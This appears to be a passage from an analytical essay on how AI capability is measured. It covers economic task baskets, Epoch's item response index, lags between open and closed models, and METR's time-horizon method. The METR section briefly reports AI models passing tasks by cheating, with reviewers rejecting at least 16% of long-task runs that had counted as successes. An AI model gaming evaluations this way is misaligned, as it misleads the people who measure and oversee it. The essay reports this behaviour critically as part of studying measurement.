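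The best results were 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, even though both baskets came from paid work and researchers tested models on them within about a month of each other. The baskets differ in both grading and tasks. GDPval gives the model a self-contained request and the files it needs, while many Remote Labor Index projects require a complete product in a specialised format, such as an animation or a 3D model. Models have improved since, so neither figure describes today's AI, but the gap shows that people who draw a basket from the economy still have a wide choice of tasks.

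The headline scores of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do not weight tasks by economic value. GDPval used wages to choose which occupations to include, but each occupation has 30 of the 1,320 tasks, so one with a large wage bill counts as much as one with a small wage bill. Similarly, the Remote Labor Index's main success rate counts a cheap project as much as an expensive one.

Both also exclude physical work, and neither tests whether a worker can negotiate with a client over weeks or coordinate with colleagues. Unpaid work, such as looking after relatives, has no wage to use as a weight. A dollar-weighted score could also miss abilities that matter for safety, such as hacking, because a task's danger has little to do with what employers pay for it.

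GDPval-AA, the test that Artificial Analysis dropped from its index in October, uses 220 of the GDPval tasks. Its ratings are now anchored to an AI model instead of human experts, so they don't directly show how close any model is to a human professional.

Even a basket with true economic weights would go out of date as AI took over tasks. Imagine an economy that pays $60 million a year for bookkeeping and $40 million for building inspection. A model scores 90% on bookkeeping tasks and 20% on inspection tasks, so its weighted score is

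0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20 = 62.

Companies then automate most of the bookkeeping. They now pay people $10 million for bookkeeping and $50 million for inspection. With weights based on the new wages, the same model scores

(10/60) × 90 + (50/60) × 20 ≈ 32.

The index has fallen by almost half because the model was useful, which shifted the wage-based weights towards work that AI still does badly. Index maintainers do something similar when they shift weight away from saturated tests.

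Including what companies pay for AI bookkeeping would help only partly. If they bought three times as much bookkeeping at 2% of the old price, their spending on it would still fall by 94%. Keeping the original weights avoids the sudden fall, but the index would then describe the economy of an earlier year. A maintainer could publish both versions. The old weights would show how much of the earlier workload the model can do, and the new ones would show how much it can do of the work people are still paid for.

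## Can a statistical model put old and new tests on one scale?

A weighted average only works if every model has a score on every test, and models released years apart have rarely taken all the same tests. In early November 2026, only 15 of the 110 language models in Raschka's gallery had a total score on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. An item response model avoids this problem by estimating the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tests together. Exam researchers developed the method to compare students who had taken different exams. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies it to AI, using an approach that Ho and colleagues set out in December 2025.

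### The formula

The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

*C* is the AI model's capability, which is the same across all benchmarks. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which the formula predicts a score of 50%. The benchmark's slope, *α*, determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. The slope is steeper when the benchmark's questions are closer to each other in difficulty.

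Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI-1, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. WeirdML therefore separates models over a wider range of capability but is less sensitive to small differences near the middle of that range.

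Suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and that a model's capability rises from 120 to 140:

| Capability | Benchmark with difficulty 100 | Benchmark with difficulty 140 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 88% | 12% |
| 140 | 98% | 50% |
| Gain | +10 | +38 |

Someone who saw only the easier benchmark would think the model had barely improved, but in the formula both gains come from the same 20-point increase in capability.

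### Linking tests through shared models

Imagine an old model that scores 20% on an easy test and has never taken a hard one, and a new model that scores 60% on the hard test and has never taken the easy one. A third model, released between them, scores 80% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the capability gaps are the differences in log-odds divided by 0.1:

old to middle: (1.39 + 1.39)/0.1 ≈ 27.7,

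middle to new: (0.41 + 2.20)/0.1 ≈ 26.0.

The new model is therefore about 54 points above the old one, although they have no test in common.

This calculation assumed that the two tests have equal slopes, and checking that requires a second linking model. If the second model scores 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one, its log-odds are 0.81 higher than the first linking model's on both tests, so the slopes are equal. If it scored 36% on the hard test instead, the difference there would be 1.62. The hard test's slope would then be twice as steep as the easy test's, and the gap between the middle and new models would shrink from 26 points to 13.

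The method needs many models that have each taken several tests and scored away from the floor and ceiling. If no model had taken tests from both of two separate groups, the method could not estimate the distance between those groups. For this reason, Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

They fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by least squares. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty discourages extreme values. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

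### A relative of the price regression

If all benchmarks have the same slope, the formula can be rewritten as

ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = *αC* − *αD* = model effect + test effect.

The statistical model has the same form as the time-product dummy regression for prices, with AI models in place of periods and tests in place of products. A test that only one AI model has taken provides no information about how that model compares with others, just as a product sold in only one period provides none about how prices changed between periods.

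Ho and colleagues' version differs by letting slopes vary and by minimising errors in percentage scores instead of in log-odds. The second choice avoids infinite values when a model scores 0% or 100%, but it can change the measured pace of progress considerably.

The hypothetical models A, B and C show how. Their average gain in log-odds was 1.74 from A to B and 1.50 from B to C, a slight slowdown. When I fitted the full formula to their six test scores by least squares, without the penalty, the gain from B to C was about half the gain from A to B.

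The fit follows the easy test, where the log-odds gains were 1.79 and 0.81. It predicts that model A would score about 0.1% on the hard test, but model A scored 2%. That two-point error is large in log-odds but adds little to the squared error that the fit minimizes. The other five predictions are almost exact. A statistical model can therefore match every score to within two percentage points and still give a debatable answer about whether progress slowed.

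With only three AI models and two tests, a statistical model has almost as many free parameters as scores. Ho and colleagues had about five scores for each parameter, so their data constrained the fit much more. Capability estimates are still poorly constrained for any AI model that scores mostly near the floor, where a few percentage points can correspond to a large difference in capability.

### Anchoring on models instead of tests

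The scores alone cannot determine where zero falls on the scale or how large its units are, so whoever fits the model has to fix two values. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes.

Ho and colleagues fixed them with a test. They gave WinoGrande, the common-sense reasoning benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index uses two models as anchors instead, with Epoch AI setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The conversion is

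index = 130 + 20 × (*C* − *C*(Sonnet)) / (*C*(GPT-5) − *C*(Sonnet)).

GPT-4's score is 130 + 20 × (1.60 − 1.81)/(2.65 − 1.81) = 125.0. An early version of the public table, based on slightly different data, lists 125.7.

Epoch AI's scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5 are arbitrary. It could have chosen 0 and 1 instead, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The ratio between two score differences would be the same whichever two numbers were chosen. On the paper's scale, for example, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.25 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

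Exam boards call putting different exams on one scale "equating". They often link two exams through shared questions, because students learn between one sitting and the next. An AI model with fixed weights doesn't learn between tests, so it can take both a 2024 test and a 2026 test, which makes it an unusually good link. A test shared between models is a worse link, because models may saturate it or have been trained on its answers.

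Models have weaknesses as anchors too. Their scores depend on how much reasoning they do and on the software around them, and a developer can withdraw a model before anyone runs it on the newest tests. An error in an anchor's estimated capability also stretches or compresses the whole scale. Price indices for AI have the same problem.

### Data and robustness

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), based on the slope of a line through all the models that set a new record. Given the distance between the two anchors, that is about 13 index points a year. Comparing only GPT-4 with GPT-5 gives about 0.44 units a year, because GPT-4 was so far ahead when it came out.

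The formula accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about ten percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell GPT-4 from GPT-5, but competing models released in the same month often differ by less than the typical error.

The trend held in several checks. When the researchers randomly removed benchmarks and refitted the formula 100 times, the median pace was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data as well as the S-shaped curve. Using a different benchmark as the anchor changed the estimates only slightly.

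However, randomly removing benchmarks can't reveal a bias shared by the whole collection. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a random subset would lean the same way. If models had improved more slowly at managing long projects, for example, none of the 100 refits would have shown it.

They also looked for signs that developers had trained towards particular tests, by comparing nine benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published results against ten on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress at the measured pace, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, the check could easily miss a moderate effect, and a developer can train towards a test without publishing results on it.

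Adding about 100 older results, from before 2023, had a larger effect. The measured pace fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, although the estimates for individual models hardly moved (GPT-5 went from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4 from 1.60 to 1.62). The pace fell mainly because the trend now covered some slower years, for which there are few data. In this longer series, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.0 unit and the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6, though Ho and colleagues warn that the GPT-3 estimate is unreliable. Many users had the impression that the earlier jump was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that people noticed the later one less because OpenAI released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

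The statistical model doesn't solve the weighting problem either. It uses one overall score per benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence. If two coding tests measure the same skill, that skill counts twice, as it does in a simple average. Fitting the model to individual questions would solve the splitting problem, but only total scores are available for many benchmarks.

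### The Bayesian version

Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. It reports the average of each model's capability range as the model's score, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the fit's assumptions. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the current fit, up from 39 and 147 in an early version. The benchmarks run from GSM8K and MMLU to recent tests such as FrontierCode and OSWorld 2.0.

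The new version also treats errors near the floor and ceiling differently. It assumes that a benchmark's random error has a standard deviation of

2*σ_b* × √(*μ*(1 − *μ*)),

where *μ* is the predicted score and *σ_b* is the benchmark's error at a predicted score of 50%. If *σ_b* is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is only about 0.6 points at a predicted score of 0.1%. An actual score of 2% would then be about three standard deviations away, so the fit can no longer dismiss model A's result on the hard test so cheaply.

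Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and the highest achievable score counts as 100%. Epoch AI gives an error rate of 43% for the first version of the easier FrontierMath tiers, so the maximum raw score is 57%. Raw scores of 27% and 50% then become 47% and 88%, and the distance between them in log-odds grows from 1.0 to 2.1. Finding faulty questions can therefore change how far apart the strongest models seem, even if no model is run again.

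### What new benchmarks do to old scores

An item response index can add a new benchmark without the visible break that a conventional index has when its maintainers change the tests, because it fits old and new benchmarks together. However, this joint fit can change past scores. Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift slightly even if its own benchmark results haven't changed.

Claude 3 Opus was 1.05 points above GPT-4 in Epoch AI's early table and about 0.3 points above it in another version. Both gaps are small, but which model set the record in early 2024 could plausibly depend on the version.

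Because the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, a change in either model's raw estimate shifts the scores of other models instead. Suppose new results lower GPT-5's raw estimate enough to cut the raw distance between the two anchors by 5%, and all other raw estimates stay the same. A model at 158 would move to 130 + 28/0.95, or about 159.5, and one at 170 would move to about 172. Errors in the anchors' raw estimates therefore affect frontier scores more as the frontier moves further from the anchors. Epoch AI already puts GPT-5.5 at around 158, about 8 points above GPT-5.

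A maintainer could avoid revising past scores by freezing the difficulties and slopes of old benchmarks and estimating only those of new ones. But this would also preserve early mistakes, such as overestimates of a benchmark's difficulty made when it was new. Refitting corrects these errors once better models arrive. Statistical offices face the same choice when they splice new months onto a published price series.

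### Are the points equal?

Claims about the pace of progress require an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts. Epoch AI describes its index as such a scale, so going from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. When the index launched, for example, each 5-point gain went with roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete.

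The equal spacing of points on the capability scale comes from the decision to use the same simple curve for all benchmarks. That choice is convenient and fits well, but it is still an assumption, and it cannot be proved from the scores. A different scale could use a number that doubles with every 5 points of fitted capability. If each benchmark's curve were redrawn to match, the new scale would predict exactly the same score for every model on every test, but a steady rise on the old scale would become exponential growth on the new one.

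The index makes it safer to compare the pace of progress from year to year, because it allows for difficulty, which individual percentages don't. If the frontier rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next, the odds of solving the questions on a typical benchmark have risen faster in the second year.

### The Progress Index and open models

Artificial Analysis now also has an item response index, the Progress Index. The company's *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations. The company sensibly uses it for charts of change over time and still uses the Intelligence Index to show which developers lead today.

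Raschka used version 1 of the Progress Index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that he chose it because the Intelligence Index changes often. For each major open model since May 2024, he found the earliest public closed model with an equal or higher score. The lag is the number of days from that closed model's release to the public release of the open model's weights.

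Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, and most lags were between two and six months. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models with a score of 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days before that date. The lag had grown by a month because no stronger open model had appeared.

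A lag in days depends only on the order of the models, so it stays the same however the scale is stretched. By contrast, the 31-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Kimi means little unless the reader knows what a Progress Index point represents, and it cannot be compared with a gap in ECI points.

But the order can depend on the index. The table compares some published lags with lags I calculated from Epoch AI's early ECI table, using the same rule as Raschka:

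| Open model | ECI | Earliest closed model at that level | Lag on the ECI | Published lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128.1 | GPT-4o (128.4) | 71 days | 71 days (Progress Index) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 132.4 | o1-preview (134.7) | 105 days | 9.8 months (Intelligence Index) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 138.0 | o1 (140.8) | 34 days | 130 days (Progress Index) |

The two item response indices give the same lag for Llama, but their lags for DeepSeek-R1 differ by a factor of almost four. The longer lag, 130 days, runs back from R1's release to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The ECI puts o1-mini, at its highest setting, only 1.2 points below R1, but that is enough to move the match to o1, released in December. Because closed models arrive in discrete releases, a tiny change in a score can change the lag by months.

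The figure for DeepSeek-V3 comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal page by yaroslavvb that applies a similar rule to Intelligence Index scores. It matches DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which the ECI places nearly six points below DeepSeek-V3. The two probably differ because the Intelligence Index now consists of tests meant for much stronger models, so models from 2024 bunch together near the bottom. The page's lags for recent models are shorter, at 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, and are probably more reliable.

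SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* avoids the floor in another way, by dividing the history into eras and comparing models on the benchmarks that mattered in each. It uses four benchmarks for 2022 to 2024. This method gives fair comparisons within an era but no common scale for measuring progress across eras.

Most estimates for 2026 are fairly close together despite these differences. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a range of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute.

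The two sources agree less about whether open models are catching up. The institute's range was six to ten months for most of 2025, so its figures show them catching up. Epoch AI's earlier average was three months and 7 points, which would mean open models had fallen slightly further behind. I wouldn't put much weight on either trend, because the differences are only a month or so and the lags jump whenever a new model comes out.

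The measured lag also depends on the level of performance chosen for the comparison. In a discussion of *How far behind are open models*, a reader matched DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models about five months older at some score thresholds and eight to nine months older at others. The post's author thought this sounded right and said some thresholds might be judgement calls. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If they do, all these methods understate the true lag.

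### One ability or several?

The formula gives each model a single capability score, so a model that beats another on one test should beat it on all of them, apart from random error. In practice, models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern.

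Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data for Epoch AI, in work that Ho and colleagues summarise. Burnham used principal component analysis, which looks for the few patterns that account for most of the differences between models. The first pattern was close to the general capability in the index. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. Together the two patterns explained most of the variation in scores.

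Humans fit even less well on a single scale. Suppose a typical adult scores 95% on a set of visual puzzles and 5% on contest mathematics, while a model scores 20% and 90%. The adult's *C* would have to be higher than the model's to fit the puzzle scores but lower to fit the mathematics scores, so no choice of difficulties and positive slopes can fit both.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* responds to this problem by adding human results to the data and giving each test taker four abilities. In a standard formula of this type,

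score = σ(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *d*),

where the *θ*s are the test taker's abilities, the *a*s show how much the benchmark draws on each one, and *d* reflects its difficulty. The adult can now be ahead on one ability and behind on another. ADeLe, an evaluation method from 2025, goes much further and describes tasks on 18 dimensions.

Adding dimensions to the statistical model never worsens its fit to the existing scores, but it requires more data and makes each dimension harder to interpret. An AI model with an ability of 150 in coding and 130 in mathematics could equally be described as having a general ability of 140 and a tilt of 10 towards coding. Both descriptions use two numbers and make identical predictions, so the scores can't show which pair is the natural one.

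Defenders of a single scale can reply that it predicts scores well. One number per model accounted for 86% of the variation in Ho and colleagues' data, and for an average of 81% on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. In the comparison of 16 agent systems in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, one factor likewise accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in benchmark scores.

These percentages are high partly because the models come from different years. Suppose a model's coding ability is *g* + *u* and its mathematical ability is *g* − *u*, where *g* rises with each generation and *u* is the developer's emphasis. If *g* has a variance of 9 across all the models and *u* has a variance of 1, a single factor explains 90% of the variation. Yet within a generation, the better a model is at coding, the worse it is at mathematics. A high overall percentage therefore supports using the index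 to compare models from 2023 with models from 2026. It is much weaker evidence that the index can show which of two current rivals is better, or whether progress in one field has stalled.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It puts them on the same scale as its general index, so a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. A developer interested only in software can use the software engineering index alone.

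Combining separate abilities into a single rate of progress requires choosing weights again. The one-dimensional fit produces a single figure without anyone choosing weights explicitly, but its implicit weights depend on which benchmarks are in the data and how sharply each one separates the models.

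## Can human working time serve as a fixed unit?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their capabilities in hours of human work, a more familiar unit than points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the model spends on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

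### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR begins with tasks that a program can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the original suite of 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps of software work that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 took between a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven were machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each.

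METR then pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person finishes in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the length is one hour.

Each model also attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

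probability of success = σ(*β*(log₂*h* − log₂*t*)).

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response formula, except that a task's difficulty comes from how long people take to do it instead of from the AI models' scores.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 0.6. The formula predicts a 35% chance of success on a two-hour task and 77% on a 15-minute task. Success reaches 80% at about 12 minutes, which is the model's 80% horizon. These percentages are averages over quite different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

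In the original 2025 results, GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds and o3 had one of about 110 minutes. The 50% horizon of frontier models had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

### The same hours, different tasks

A model's horizon depends on which tasks METR uses, even though an hour is always the same length. Two tasks that each take people an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, and a suite with more tasks that are easier for AI gives every model a longer horizon. METR's researchers were more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon because an unusually easy or hard suite would shift every model's horizon in the same direction.

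A revision in January 2026 moved the trend as well. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that models could easily pass by cheating. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR also switched to different testing software and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Some of the horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
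|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new suite, the weakest models' horizons fell and the stronger models' horizons rose, so measured progress became faster. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times the first GPT-4's on the old suite (4.7 doublings) and 61 times on the new one (5.9 doublings). For all models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but both calculations used the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR had not re-tested.

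METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them. The new doubling time is within the old confidence interval, but this offers limited reassurance because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite came from the old one.

Changing the software mattered less overall, though it shifted some individual estimates. On the old set of tasks, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and the estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78.

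### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the hardest took people about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

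Unlike on an ordinary benchmark, saturation on METR's scale appears as a sharp rise in the upper end of the confidence interval, because there are too few failures to show at what task length the success rate falls. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the six-hour estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but its confidence interval extends below six hours, so the apparent doubling could have been mostly noise.

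Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointed out that the suite has much more headroom if the standard is 80% or 95% success. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's risk report of May 2026 gave the public frontier a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (5 to 61) and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). The top of the range is about 12 times the bottom for the 50% horizon and about three times for the 80% horizon, which supports Marcus's point for 80%. METR is more sceptical about very high standards, saying that a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

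Cheating adds to the uncertainty on long tasks. In the same risk report, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, and several people then check them, so a horizon in this range depends partly on their judgement.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite. Harder tasks would fix this, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays at least $50 an hour. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part. METR had already timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in the January suite and used estimates for the other 26.

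METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

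A result of one working week is less reliable than GPT-4's four minutes if it depends on estimates of how long people would need. Both results use the same unit, but nobody has timed people on many of the longest tasks.

METR has also tried money as a unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. The first trial used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. This method has no pass mark, so it can register small improvements, and it includes the cost of computing. But wages and computing prices change over time, so a dollar is a less stable unit than an hour.

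### Horizons in real use

A model's measured horizon can depend heavily on the source of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about two hours on METR's original suite. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, put it at 3.5 hours for requests through the company's programming interface (API) and 19 hours for conversations on Claude.ai. The gap between two hours and 19 is just over three doublings, or about 14 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

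The horizons are longer partly because users choose which tasks to bring to the model. Suppose a model could do 30 out of 100 eight-hour tasks. If users roughly know its strengths, they might bring it 24 of those 30 and only 16 of the other 70. It would then succeed on 24 of 40, or 60%, instead of 30%. This selection is probably stronger for long tasks, since trying a hopeless one can waste more of the user's time, so it flattens the curve and moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

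Claude.ai users can also break a project into steps and correct mistakes along the way. If a model gets each step of a five-step project right 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the whole project alone 17% of the time. If a user checks each step and allows a second try, the success rate rises to 91% per step and 62% for the whole project. API requests usually have no person correcting the model at each turn, which helps explain why the API horizon is much closer to METR's.

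The methods also differ. Anthropic had Claude estimate from the conversations how long a person would have needed and whether the task had succeeded, while METR timed people on most tasks and scored the results with automatic checks. The 19-hour figure is best read as a description of what people accomplished with Claude on tasks they thought suitable for it. It doesn't mean that Sonnet 4.5 could do 19-hour tasks alone.

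Real work can also give much shorter horizons than METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks on their own inside the company:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with each group at the middle of its range on a log scale, gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. At that rate the horizon doubles about every five months, though this estimate is very rough because each curve is fitted to only two points. In November, METR's figure for the best models was about a working week. Success rates at OpenAI also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run its models.

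Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively, but Naam gets them by converting Epoch AI's index points into hours, which may account for some of the gap.

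Some of the gap may also come from whose hours the companies count. METR once gave models and contractors a small set of real problems from its own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software, and the models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, adjusting for the same difference would shrink a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. Naam's warning would still apply to anyone who reads METR's hours as an experienced employee's.

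### Whose hours?

METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as tasks that a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. It adds that its times probably overestimate how long an expert familiar with the work would take.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the timed people are a small and biased sample. The sample is small for the tasks that matter most. The original study had more than 800 timed attempts, but only 286 were successful attempts on the roughly 104 tasks of a minute or longer, an average of fewer than three per task.

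*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this matters. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because people who succeed at a task tend to be faster. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

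The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error shared by all tasks doesn't affect it. If every recorded time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. An error that varies with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short.

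METR's results on SWE-bench Verified suggest that such an error can be large. Annotators for that benchmark estimated how long each task would take an engineer familiar with the code. With those estimates, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. METR found that the estimates fell further below contractors' times on the easiest tasks than on the others. This makes weak models' horizons too short and measured growth too fast, which may explain much of the difference in doubling times.

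### Beyond well-specified software tasks

Witkin and Marcus object that METR tests mainly software work, and Witkin adds that the tasks are unrealistic. They rarely require a model to manage scarce resources and never require it to deal with other people or AI agents. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. It scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier ones. However, performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. METR has also found that time horizons are growing exponentially in other fields, though their lengths differ greatly between fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

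That reply supports the trend more than it supports human working time as a unit. An AI model's time horizon is only meaningful in fields where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, cite METR's own finding that this relationship was weak for questions about videos, and another study that found it weak across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

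The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evidently, a model with a time horizon of a working week on checkable tasks can still fail at part of a METR researcher's job.

### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 minutes to 30 counts as the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether those two steps are equally hard for AI models. They used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models but let difficulty follow a flexible curve in log time instead of a straight line.

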